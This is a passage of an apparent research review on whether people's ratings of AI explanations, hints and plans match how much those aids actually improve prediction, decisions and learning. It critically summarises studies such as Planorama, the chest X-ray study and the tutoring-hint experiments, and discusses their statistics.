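These numbers are invented, but they show that ratings and accuracy may be positively correlated only because the system is usually right.

Alipour and colleagues concluded that when the system was wrong, the explanations people rated more highly were more misleading. Explanations with low ratings may also have been more useful than people thought. If someone asks what a man is doing and the heatmap highlights a tree, a person could give the explanation a low rating and use it to predict correctly that the answer will be wrong. This would fit the finding that explanations overall helped most when the system failed.

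### Feeling able to predict a system

Ratings of helpfulness or satisfaction may be the wrong ones to compare with prediction, and people might judge more accurately if asked directly how predictable a system is. Schuff and colleagues developed a six-item questionnaire for this purpose, in which people rate statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" from 1 to 7.

They tried it with a simple text classifier that adds up a positive or negative score for each word. The classifier makes consistent mistakes, such as treating "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants studied 20 restaurant reviews with the classifier's outputs, predicted its output for new reviews, and then completed the questionnaire. Some saw each word's score in a heatmap, some saw the same scores in a bar chart, and others saw no explanation.

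Across all 200 people, how well people thought they could predict the classifier had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well they did. A positive relationship appeared in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and several other factors. Trust may have hidden this relationship in the raw figures, because people who trusted the classifier more felt better able to predict it but were worse at it. A developer who looked only at the questionnaire scores would still have learned almost nothing about who could predict the system.

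Perceived and actual predictability also responded to different changes. People who saw heatmaps gave higher ratings than people who saw bar charts, although both displays carried the same information and neither group predicted better. For two further groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, which made the classifier's behaviour less consistent. People's predictions became clearly less accurate, but their ratings did not fall detectably. Each of these groups had only 25 people, so the study could have missed a small fall.

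The questionnaire can detect unpredictability in other settings. In an earlier test with coloured shapes and arbitrary classes, ratings varied with how many examples people had seen and how consistent the system was. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people who read restaurant reviews relied on their own sense of what the reviews meant and overestimated what they knew about the classifier, which could not happen with the shapes.

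### Plausible explanations from language models

Written explanations from language models often contain facts and arguments that people can judge for themselves. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether explanations that people find plausible also lead them to correct conclusions about the model. In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 said it was not hard to find.

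Chen and colleagues measured this with what they call simulation precision:

precision = inferences that match the model's answer ÷ all inferences that readers draw

Readers skipped follow-up questions that the explanation didn't settle. On yes/no questions, about 80% of the inferences they drew from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explanations were correct. The study didn't test readers without explanations, so this figure doesn't measure how useful the explanations were.

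Other annotators rated how plausible each explanation was, judging whether its facts were correct and its argument coherent. Chen and colleagues had four explanations for each question, two from each model, and calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision among the four. The average was about 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method. They concluded that training a model to produce explanations people approve of may not make its behaviour easier to predict. The Casablanca example suggests why, since the explanation deserves a high rating as a statement about Morocco but gave no sign that GPT-4 would fail to apply the same fact to the next question.

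The correlation is very low, but the comparison was not very sensitive. Chen and colleagues argue that noise cannot account for the low correlation, because different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. This suggests that the plausibility ratings were consistent, but it does not show that the precision scores were. Each explanation had ten follow-up questions, and readers could infer an answer to little more than half of them. With six usable questions and a true precision of 80%, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 16 points. The averages for the four kinds of explanation differed by only about 7 points, although individual explanations may have differed more.

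In a separate check, the researchers made a model explain an answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. The plausibility comparison did not include explanations this bad, and people might have recognised them if it had. The comparison therefore shows only that plausibility is a poor guide among ordinary explanations.

Later researchers have mainly changed what readers have to predict. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends precision to tasks with many possible outputs, such as writing text, by checking whether the model's output falls within the range a reader would expect. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from models without special training did not help any of five other language models predict the explaining models' behaviour.

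Hong and Roth also asked their 28 participants how confident they were in each prediction. Once participants could see explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations came in the second phase, so part of either increase could be due to practice. Some explanations led people to abandon correct predictions. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police work dangerous, but it didn't. Someone who feels much surer after reading an explanation would naturally call it helpful, although confidence is not itself a rating of the explanation.

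### Accurate explanations and missed warnings

The results from Baer's and Alipour's teams suggest that, in general, ratings are informative when explanations are accurate and fail when people need a warning. But the two studies involved different kinds of failure. In the wavy-line experiment, the AI was always right and the heatmap was sometimes wrong. In the photograph experiment, the system was sometimes wrong, and the researchers did not control how faithfully the explanations reflected its workings. Neither study can show what happens when a faithful explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

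Accurate explanations do not seem to be enough to make ratings informative. Schuff and colleagues showed people the exact word weights their classifier used, yet people's ratings of how predictable the classifier was had almost no simple correlation with their success at predicting it. This is not a direct test, because the correlation included people who saw no explanations and the questionnaire was about the classifier rather than the explanations. But among people who saw fully correct heatmaps and scored below 80%, ratings were also unrelated to how well they could predict the AI.

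More evidence supports the idea that ratings fail as warnings, partly because people can behave more cautiously than their ratings suggest. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked people whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI that was right only half the time. Some people also saw explanations, which ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. They followed the AI's suggestions less often than people without explanations, but reported trusting it more. The evidence for this higher trust is weak because only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire.

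Hase and Bansal's results neither support nor contradict the rule. They found almost no relationship between ratings and how well students predicted the model. The model was wrong on half of their test items, so if higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right and worse ones when it was wrong, as in the experiment with photographs, the two effects could have cancelled out. But their students knew whether the model had been right about the original input, so the same mechanism may not have applied.

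Average ratings may reveal that an explanation is poor when an individual's rating does not. The share of people who said they understood the AI fell from 59% with fully correct heatmaps to 40% and 37% with the two least correct kinds. A developer who compared average ratings would have chosen the best version. A user who saw only one version had nothing to compare it with, and more than a third of those with the worst heatmaps said they understood an AI that they could hardly predict.

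Baer and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately. The most informative case would be a faithful explanation of a flawed model, such as a heatmap that shows a classifier relying on the snow behind a wolf. People may rate the heatmap poorly because it shows bad reasoning, even though they could use it to predict when the model will fail.

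## Ratings compared with the decisions that explanations support

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-rated explanations improve people's decisions about how far to trust an AI's forecast. A machine-learning model forecast a French household's electricity use one week ahead, and SHAP scored how much each input had contributed. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then turned the scores into a few bullet points of plain English. In an earlier study by the same group, an automated grader had given explanations from these models average ratings of 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

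The readers in the new study were also GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which made all 2,730 judgements. No people took part. The models could see the inputs and SHAP scores whether or not they had an explanation. The table shows how often they were correct in each of the five experiments, with two rows for the last one.

| Task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
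| The same task, in an experiment with a placebic control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five past weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not improve accuracy, but with only 60 test weeks the study could have missed a real benefit. In the fourth experiment, for example, the odds of a correct answer with explanations could have been from 0.75 to 4.6 times the odds without them.

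Estimating the error was also a poor test of usefulness. The readers chose one of four size bands, and the errors of 29 of the 60 forecasts fell into the same band. Anyone who always chose that band would have been right 48% of the time, better than the readers' average in any condition. Perhaps the size of the error could not be predicted from the data, in which case no explanation of the data could have helped.

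In the last experiment, the researchers corrupted the record of past consumption so that winter weeks looked low and summer weeks looked high, then ran the forecasting model again. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the false figures. The experiments on prediction had not tested this combination of a faithful explanation and a wrong output. Readers with an explanation caught half as many of the bad forecasts as readers without one, which was the study's only clear effect on accuracy.

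Average accuracy could easily hide this harm. On normal forecasts, the explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, which may be due to chance. If that gain is real, the explanations would improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 18% of forecasts came from corrupted data. A developer who tested them only on normal forecasts would see a small benefit, but the explanations would still make users less accurate when the data was corrupted.

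The results for language models do not directly apply to people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations from the same data they later read, so the models had little to learn from them. Someone who can't interpret a table of SHAP scores might gain much more from a plain-English version. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the explanations would mislead people even more than they misled the models, because fluent writing sways people more easily, but they have not tested this.

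### Placebic controls

An explanation can affect readers through the information it contains or simply because there is some text to read. A placebic explanation separates the two. If one group sees no explanation, another sees a placebic one and a third sees a real one, then

effect of the real explanation = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

The first bracket is the effect of showing text at all, and the second is the effect of the information in it.

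Lukassen and colleagues used this design in their second experiment. Their placebic explanations were real explanations of a different week. The readers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.0% | 45.8% | 47.9% |
| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.95 |

The researchers conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content did not. The figures only partly support this. Placebic explanations raised confidence about two-thirds as much as real ones did, so content may have had some effect. The increase was significant for real explanations and just short of significance for placebic ones, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. The first experiment also compared real explanations with none on the same task, and found that they did not significantly raise confidence.

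An explanation of the wrong week also makes definite claims, which may conflict with the data in front of the reader. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Beyond Satisfaction* that false or random explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline. Their own placebic explanations restate what people already know.

They tested these on a decision unfamiliar to most people, when to start claiming a Social Security pension in the United States. Those who claim later get larger monthly payments for fewer years. The 189 participants practised on ten invented cases, trying to choose the age that would bring in the most money overall, and saw the best answer after each one. A third saw only the answer. Another third also saw a placebic explanation, such as a statement that claiming at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest saw the answer with an "actionable" explanation,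 which gave a reason they could use again, such as that this person will live a long time and should claim late to get larger payments. Everyone then worked through ten more cases without explanations and rated their satisfaction with the practice section on a seven-point scale. The two groups shown explanations also rated, on similar scales, their satisfaction with the AI and how much its explanations had helped.

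| Measure | Actionable compared with placebic |
|---|---|
| Average error in the test | Smaller (2.52 years against 3.05) |
| Bonus earned for accuracy | Higher |
| Satisfaction with the AI | Equivalent to within half a point |
| Satisfaction with the practice section | No significant difference, but equivalence not shown |
| How much the explanations helped | No significant difference, but equivalence not shown |

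People without explanations were off by 2.87 years on average. The actionable explanations reduced this error by about 0.35 years. That reduction fell just short of statistical significance, but the explanations did lead to significantly higher bonuses. Performance with the placebic explanations was equivalent to performance without any explanation, to within half a year.

Shymanski and colleagues say in their summary that people found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. They showed this on only one of the three scales, and two of that scale's three statements were about enjoying the AI or working with it. The scale that asked whether the explanations had helped is closer to a rating of usefulness. Placebic explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower on it, but the study was too small to confirm that the difference was real. People may therefore have had some sense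 of which explanations were empty, though their test results showed the difference more clearly.

Individual participants with smaller errors did think the explanations had helped more (a correlation of 0.32) and were more satisfied with the practice section (0.39), though not with the AI (0.07). But participants saw their error after every test case and gave their ratings at the end, so they already knew how well they had done. Someone who did well after reading placebic explanations could easily credit the explanations. Shymanski and colleagues therefore argue that the ratings reflected people's performance more than the quality of the explanations.

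Placebic explanations don't always please people either. The group that received them was no more satisfied with the practice section than the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues also report mixed results in their review of earlier work. In a study of a system that recommended healthy choices, real and placebic explanations raised trust equally. In another, placebic explanations raised trust only when people thought they came from a human.

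### Over-reliance on explained advice

An explanation often changes how readily people accept an AI's advice. Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, the effect of an explanation on accuracy is

change in accuracy = *qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*

where *q* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* is the rise in how often people accept right advice, and *b* is the rise in how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose an explanation makes people 5 points more likely to accept any advice, good or bad. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises by 2 points. If it is right half the time, accuracy stays the same, and if it is right 30% of the time, accuracy falls by 2 points. An explanation can therefore improve results just by making people more trusting, provided that the AI is usually right.

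Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, looked for such effects in 320 people. Participants judged either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o gave them predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

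Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, possibly because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, people with explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for the wrong ones. By the formula above, a modest change of this kind would barely affect accuracy with an AI that is right 70% of the time.

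The same problem appeared among people with medical training. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to read 80 chest X-rays each. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. For a quarter of the images, participants saw only the suggestion. For the rest, they also saw a heatmap, a written explanation or both. The researchers told participants that a different AI had made the suggestions for each of these sets of images, although the same AI had made them all.

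Participants liked written explanations best. They gave the AI with written explanations an average rank of 1.85 out of four, where 1 was best. The AI with both written explanations and heatmaps averaged 2.05, the one with no explanation 2.98, and the one with heatmaps alone 3.11. Participants also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations.

Overall diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were about 6 percentage points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7 points less accurate than those with both. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a 7-point loss on wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by only about 2 points, which a 3-point gain on right advice would offset. A hospital that compared only preferences and average accuracy would have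 had no reason to avoid written explanations, the version with which doctors were least accurate when the AI was wrong.

Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but the written explanation contained a lot of correct information, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. An explanation can describe real features of an X-ray and still support the wrong diagnosis. Written explanations combined with heatmaps helped most when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions came with poor ones. In those cases, participants were 6 points more accurate than without an explanation.

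Some of the effects Kayser and colleagues found were no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. The benefit of combining the two kinds of explanation remained significant, but it is the less practical finding because users cannot know in advance which explanations will match the advice in this way.

People can over-rely on an AI without becoming more confident. Participants in the X-ray study were about equally likely to call a finding "definitely present" with any kind of explanation or none. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists better-calibrated decisions as a possible benefit of explanations. People's decisions are well calibrated if they are more confident when they are more likely to be right. Marusich and colleagues found no evidence that explanations improved or worsened calibration. Hong and Roth's participants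 did become much surer of their predictions after seeing explanations, but practice may account for part of that. There is more evidence that explanations make people follow wrong advice than that they make people overconfident.

### Satisfied users of an unreliable AI

The people who rate explanations highest may perform worst if high ratings go with trust and trust leads people to accept wrong answers. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found this pattern. Its 136 participants read short passages, each with a question and an answer that supposedly came from an AI, and judged whether the answer was correct. Everyone saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Each group of about 15 people saw a different kind of explanation or none. Groups with written explanations had different questions from groups with highlighted passages, so scores are comparable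 only within each half of the table.

| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **Highlighted passages** | |
| Heatmap made by integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| No explanation | 79.2% |
| Heatmap made by conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Words highlighted by people | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| **Written explanations** | |
| Explanation written by people | 76.7% |
| No explanation | 72.5% |
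| Explanation written by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
| Sentence taken from the passage | 67.5% |

Heatmaps made with a technique called integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw them performed best. On a five-point scale, they rated the heatmaps 1.2 points less helpful than other participants rated words highlighted by people. The heatmaps led to only two more correct judgements out of 120 than no explanation. The differences in performance were not statistically significant, so they don't show that the lowest-rated explanations were the most useful.

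Pafla and colleagues speculate that people who found these heatmaps unhelpful checked the passage more carefully. They did take longer to answer than people who saw human highlighting. But people without an explanation did almost as well, so the heatmaps may simply not have done the harm that more convincing explanations did.

Comparing individuals gives stronger evidence. Among the 106 people who saw explanations, those who performed better were less satisfied with the explanations (a correlation of −0.25), found them less helpful (−0.26) and trusted the AI less (−0.38). These correlations are modest, but all three are negative, and a developer would hope for positive ones.

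The AI's low accuracy may explain the correlations. Across all the groups, people accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. Almost everyone did well on the right answers, so people's scores depended mainly on how many wrong answers they caught, which gave suspicious people an advantage. If the AI had been wrong only one time in ten, missing its errors would have lowered scores much less, and the correlations would probably have been weaker.

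Participants may also have given low ratings because they performed well. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, but those who noticed that several were wrong had good reason to trust the AI less by the end, when they rated their trust and satisfaction. In that case their low ratings were a fair judgement of the AI, but they are still little evidence of whether the explanations had helped anyone catch its errors.

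Participants' helpfulness ratings, given after each question, depended more on whether the AI's answer was right than on the kind of explanation. People rated explanations of right answers as more helpful, so it is hard to compare kinds of explanation by their ratings unless the AI was right equally often with each.

The X-ray study shows that people can sometimes recognise when a bad explanation has helped them. After each image, participants rated how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right or wrong. When they had correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less medically correct heatmaps as more useful. A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant part of the chest is a good reason to doubt a diagnosis, and participants seem to have found such heatmaps useful for that reason. The wording of the question may have encouraged this, because it covered spotting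 errors as well as confirming right answers. The pattern comes from an exploratory analysis and did not appear with written explanations.

Participants in that study also rated explanations as more useful when their own decision was correct, which Kayser and colleagues take as a sign that perceived and actual usefulness are somewhat aligned. But they also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI. Since the AI was right 70% of the time, people who agreed with it were usually correct, so some of the apparent alignment could come from people rating explanations highly whenever they accepted the advice.

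Readers can miss evidence in a written explanation about whether the advice is sound. Karvetski (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed more than 55,000 forecasts from a tournament in which people predicted events and explained their reasoning. Language models scored the explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, and these scores predicted which forecasts would be accurate. Human ratings of the explanations' quality were less consistently related to accuracy, and the raters gave too much weight to length. This suggests that people who choose between forecasts by how good the explanations seem will often favour a longer explanation over a more accurate forecast. However, the forecasters were people rather than AI systems, and the study did not test whether reading their explanations improved anyone's decisions.

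## Ratings of hints, plans and study aids compared with results

People who follow a hint or a plan do the work themselves, so researchers can score their results without asking whether they were right to trust an AI's answer. Researchers can also ask them beforehand which of two plans they expect to help more. Balepur and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the basketball problem, collected these scores and predictions on a large scale.

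### Planorama

Balepur and colleagues built an interface called Planorama and gave people 150 math and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. For each question, one of four language models wrote two different plans that did not give away the answer. Participants first chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie, and then received one of the two at random. They saw its steps one at a time and could keep trying to answer for up to three minutes. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was correct and how long the person took.

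The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons, or about 19 for each pair of plans. They used the 600 plans 4,388 times, or only about seven times each.

If people had used the plan they chose, its results would have depended on who chose it. For example, confident solvers might prefer short plans and do well because of their own skill. Random assignment gives each plan a similar mix of people on average, including some who had rejected it, so researchers can also compare how people do with plans they picked and plans they turned down.

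People could write their own plan instead, and those who did were generally slower and less accurate. This suggests that the plans provided helped, although the people who wrote their own may have differed from the rest.

### Separating the plan from the person

With only seven people per plan, one plan can easily get the stronger solvers by luck. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each exam question and the skill of each candidate from the same set of answers. They treated each combination of a question and a plan as one exam item:

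probability of a correct first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the item separates strong solvers from weak ones. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the plan with the lower β made the question easier. Balepur and colleagues count that plan as more useful.

Suppose seven people use each plan and γ is 1. Their answers to other questions show that plan A went to strong solvers (skill 1) and plan B to weak ones (skill −1). Plan B is more useful once skill is taken into account, even though five of the seven succeed with plan A and only three with plan B. Strong solvers would succeed 73% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, so five successes in seven imply a difficulty close to 0 with plan A. Weak solvers would succeed only 27% of the time on such an item, so three successes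 in seven imply a lower difficulty with plan B, about −0.7.

A second equation predicts that people take longer on more difficult items and less time if they are more skilled. Balepur and colleagues used only the times of correct answers, because a long failed attempt could mean either confusion or persistence. Both equations use the same difficulty score, so a plan that makes people slower but more accurate gets an intermediate score.

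Item response theory corrects for unequal groups, but not for chance errors within them. In one question, participants had to find the average percentage of kernels that popped in three bags of popcorn. One plan averages the three bags' percentages, which gives 82. The other divides all the popped kernels by all the kernels, which is the wrong calculation but gives 81.78, and this rounds to the correct answer. One participant, apparently on this question, submitted 81.78 unrounded and corrected it on the next attempt. This still counted as a failed first try, and with seven uses per plan, one such failure lowers a plan's success rate by 14 percentage points.

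### Preferred plans and useful plans

The table shows how often people's majority vote and several alternatives picked the plan that proved more useful to people. A tie counts as half a correct pick, so guessing would score 50%.

| Way of choosing a plan | Math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice of the participants | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's choice | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
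| Scores from six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Across the 300 questions, the majority picked the less useful plan 129 times. The agreement rates imply that the majority picked the more useful plan about 152 times and that there was no majority about 19 times. Balepur and colleagues got similar results when they judged usefulness by accuracy alone, by time alone or by simple averages, so the mismatch doesn't depend on item response theory.

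GPT-4o did slightly better than the participants at choosing plans for them. The researchers suggest that outsiders may be less biased, but the difference in math was ten questions in 150, which could be chance. The agent, a version of GPT-4o, carried out each plan with the same tools as the participants. For trivia, its results were the best guide to choosing a plan, though still far from reliable.

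Developers train reward models on people's preferences and then use them in place of human raters. Balepur and colleagues report that these models matched people's preferences better than they matched usefulness. The difference was clear in trivia, where average agreement was 63% with preferences and 52% with usefulness, but very small in math, where the averages were 58% and 56%.

All six reward models did worse than chance at picking plans for the agent, choosing the plan that worked better for it only 35% to 43% of the time. They mostly chose the same plans, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

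To answer one of the trivia questions, people had to identify notable works by the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan told them to find his major films, and the other told them to find his biggest box-office hit. Most people preferred the box-office plan, perhaps because its wording was more engaging, but 67% of those who used it answered correctly on the first try, compared with 100% of those who used the other plan. Five people searched for his biggest box-office hit and landed on the page for *John Carter*, which did not help them.

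The success rates alone are weak evidence. If nine people used the box-office plan and eight used the other, a 67% success rate means three failures. Even if the plans were equally good, all three failures would occur with the box-office plan about 12% of the time. People's search records are more convincing because they show how the wording led them to the wrong page.

Even if a majority chooses badly, individuals may know what suits them. For instance, a terse plan could help an expert and confuse a beginner, and each might choose correctly. Balepur and colleagues therefore compared how people performed with plans they had chosen and with plans they had rejected. Accuracy and speed were about the same, with few detectable differences. The researchers conclude that tailoring plans to each person's stated preferences would not solve the problem.

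### The earlier study of memory aids

Some of the same researchers had already found a similar mismatch with memory aids for vocabulary. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"*, 45 students used a flashcard app to learn difficult English words for a graduate-school entrance exam. Students who got a word wrong saw one of two memory aids and rated it from 1 to 5, and the word came up again until they got it right. Students who got the word right saw both aids and chose the one they thought would help them learn best. The app counted how many turns each student needed to get a word right, and the aid with the lower average counted as the observed preference.

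Over three months, the researchers collected 2,684 preferences, made up of 1,693 choices, 389 ratings and 602 records of learning. The table shows how often different kinds of preference favoured the same memory aid, leaving out ties.

| Preferences compared | Agreement | Pairs of memory aids |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and ratings | 0.675 | 80 |
| Ratings and learning | 0.507 | 73 |
| Choices and learning | 0.407 | 59 |

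The researchers also compared each student's rating of a memory aid with the number of turns that student needed to learn the word, and found almost no correlation (−0.06). If students could tell what would help them, the correlation would be strongly negative, because higher ratings would go with fewer turns.

The researchers didn't conclude that developers should ignore ratings. One study aid linked "obtuse" to "abuse" by suggesting that people who suffer abuse may be slow to understand. It got the lowest possible rating and no votes, but the student who studied with it learned the word in one turn. A system trained only on learning speed might produce more aids like it.

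They therefore combined all three kinds of evidence in a statistical model. It assumes that each memory aid has a hidden level of effectiveness, which affects how often students choose it, how they rate it and how likely they are to get the word right on each turn. The researchers used the model to estimate which aid in each pair was more effective. They then used these estimates to train a language model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better output in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

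Combining the evidence let the researchers use 129 more pairs, mostly ones where the students' choices had been tied. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's memory aids with those of a model trained only on the 348 pairs with a clear choice. It judged the resulting model's aid better for 28% of words, worse for 18%, and tied for the rest.

This improvement seems to have come from the additional pairs rather than from better labels. When the researchers trained two models on the same pairs, one with the combined labels and one with students' choices, GPT-4 favoured them about equally (19% and 21%). For pairs with at least three votes, the combined label nearly always matched the students' choice, so the records of learning had little influence. GPT-4's judgments were also ratings of the memory aids' quality, and the researchers did not test whether students learned faster with the new model's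 aids.

### How much of the mismatch could be noise

Noisy results pull agreement between ratings and results towards 50% however well people judge. This is a serious problem for the study of memory aids, which had an average of only 3.5 records of learning per pair of aids, or fewer than two students per aid. Students needed an average of 1.24 turns with the winning aids and 2.13 with the losing ones, which the researchers call a clear gap. But the winner was by definition the aid with fewer turns, so some gap would appear even if the two were equally good. If two students used each aid, and every student had a 60% chance of getting the word right on each turn with either aid, the winners would still average about one turn fewer than the losers, leaving out ties.

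The number of pairs was also small. With 73 pairs, the margin of error on the agreement between ratings and learning is about 11 percentage points. The agreement between choices and learning was below chance at 0.407, but with 59 pairs the plausible range is about 0.28 to 0.53, so the study doesn't show that students tend to choose memory aids that hold them back.

The correlation of −0.06 does not depend on picking a winner, but it has a similar weakness, because the number of turns also depends on how hard the word is and how well the student remembers. If the choice of memory aid accounted for 5% of the variation in turns, even perfect ratings would have a correlation of only −0.22 with the number of turns.

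Planorama had far more data, but still too little to measure people's judgement precisely. Across both subjects, the majority's choice of plan agreed with the results 54% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points. If the results from seven uses of each plan identified the better one about 65% of the time, as in the earlier example with hints, the formula for noisy agreement implies that the majority was right about 63% of the time, though any figure up to about 82% would fit the data. If the results identified the better plan 80% of the time, the estimate falls to 56% and the upper limit to about 66%.

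The results cannot have been pure noise, because the agent's results matched them 62.7% of the time in trivia. If errors are independent, nothing can agree with a noisy result more often than that result is correct, so the trivia results must have been correct about which plan was more useful in roughly 63% of cases or more, give or take 8 points. Balepur and colleagues also report that five runs of their item response model produced the same winner every time, but all five used the same people's answers, so this doesn't show that new participants would produce the same winners.

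The comparison between chosen and rejected plans is stronger evidence, because it averages over many uses and does not require researchers to know which plan in a pair was better. If about two-thirds of the uses followed a comparison, as the design suggests, the margin of error would be around 5 points in each subject. If one plan in every pair had a success rate 20 points higher than the other, and people chose it three times out of four, they would have done 10 points better with chosen plans than with rejected ones. Researchers should have been able to detect that difference. If the plans differed by only 10 points and people chose the better one just as often, the advantage would have been 5 points, which researchers could have missed.

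People had also seen both plans before they started, so someone given the plan she had rejected could have borrowed ideas from the one she preferred. That would make the two plans look more alike than they were.

Even so, letting these people choose their own plans would probably not have improved their results much. They may have been poor judges, or the plans may seldom have differed enough for good judgement to matter. Either way, people's votes between plans like these are a poor guide to which will lead to better results. The evidence on memory aids supports the same conclusion but would be too limited to establish it alone.

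### Hints in a tutoring system

Students in two further experiments rated the help after using it, when they knew how their work had gone. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) studied a program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which every variable must take a value that fits a set of rules. When a student uses the program in ways typical of people who learned little, it gives a hint, such as to use the Reset button less often. In an earlier trial with 38 students, those who got such hints learned more than those who didn't.

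Conati and colleagues added pages that students could open to find out why they had received a hint. They measured learning as the improvement from a test before the session to a test after it, divided by the largest possible improvement. The 24 students who opened the pages had an average gain of 0.49, compared with 0.45 for 17 students who had hints without the pages, a difference that was not statistically significant. But those who opened the pages rated the hints as more helpful, trusted the system more to give appropriate hints and were more willing to use the hints again.

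The pages may have improved students' opinion of the hints without helping them learn, but the evidence is weak in two ways. The study had so few students that it could have missed an improvement in learning of more than half a standard deviation. The researchers also left out six students who had access to the pages but never opened them, one of whom explained that the hint had not seemed useful. The group without pages presumably included similar students, whose ratings still counted, so some of the difference in ratings may come from removing unimpressed students from only one group.

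The effect on learning seemed to depend on personality. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with the pages, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. But Conati and colleagues tested 11 traits, so there was a fair chance that at least one would appear to matter by luck.

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) followed this up with new students who scored low on conscientiousness and on need for cognition, a person's inclination towards demanding mental work. In the first study, students with a low need for cognition had spent less time on the pages. For 20 of the new students, the first page opened automatically beside each hint, and a message encouraged them to keep reading if they closed it within 27 seconds. Another 16 had to open the pages themselves, and only seven did.

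| Change to the program | Average learning gain | Ratings of how useful the hints were |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pages that students could open | 0.45 to 0.49 | Higher |
| Opening the first page automatically | 0.2 to 0.7 | Similar |

A developer who relied on these ratings would have made the first change but seen no reason to make the second, which was the one associated with a large improvement in learning. Students who saw the pages automatically also tended to find them more distracting and confusing, although these differences were not significant. In the other group, only students who chose to open the pages rated them, which probably made those ratings more favourable.

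One rating did change in the same direction as learning. Students who saw the pages automatically were more likely to say they understood why the program gave them hints. The question about understanding may have measured something that the questions about usefulness did not.

The improvement was almost three standard deviations, which is extraordinary for opening a page of text automatically, and another team would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on that figure. It is also unclear why the students improved. Bahel and colleagues found that students who spent more time looking at the pages learned more (a correlation of 0.5), but they combined the two groups for this analysis. The groups differed in both reading time and learning, which could produce a correlation by itself. The two students who spent the longest on the later pages learned very little. Perhaps the automatic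 page simply made students stop and think. A placebic control would test whether a page with no useful information works as well.

### Code suggestions for programmers

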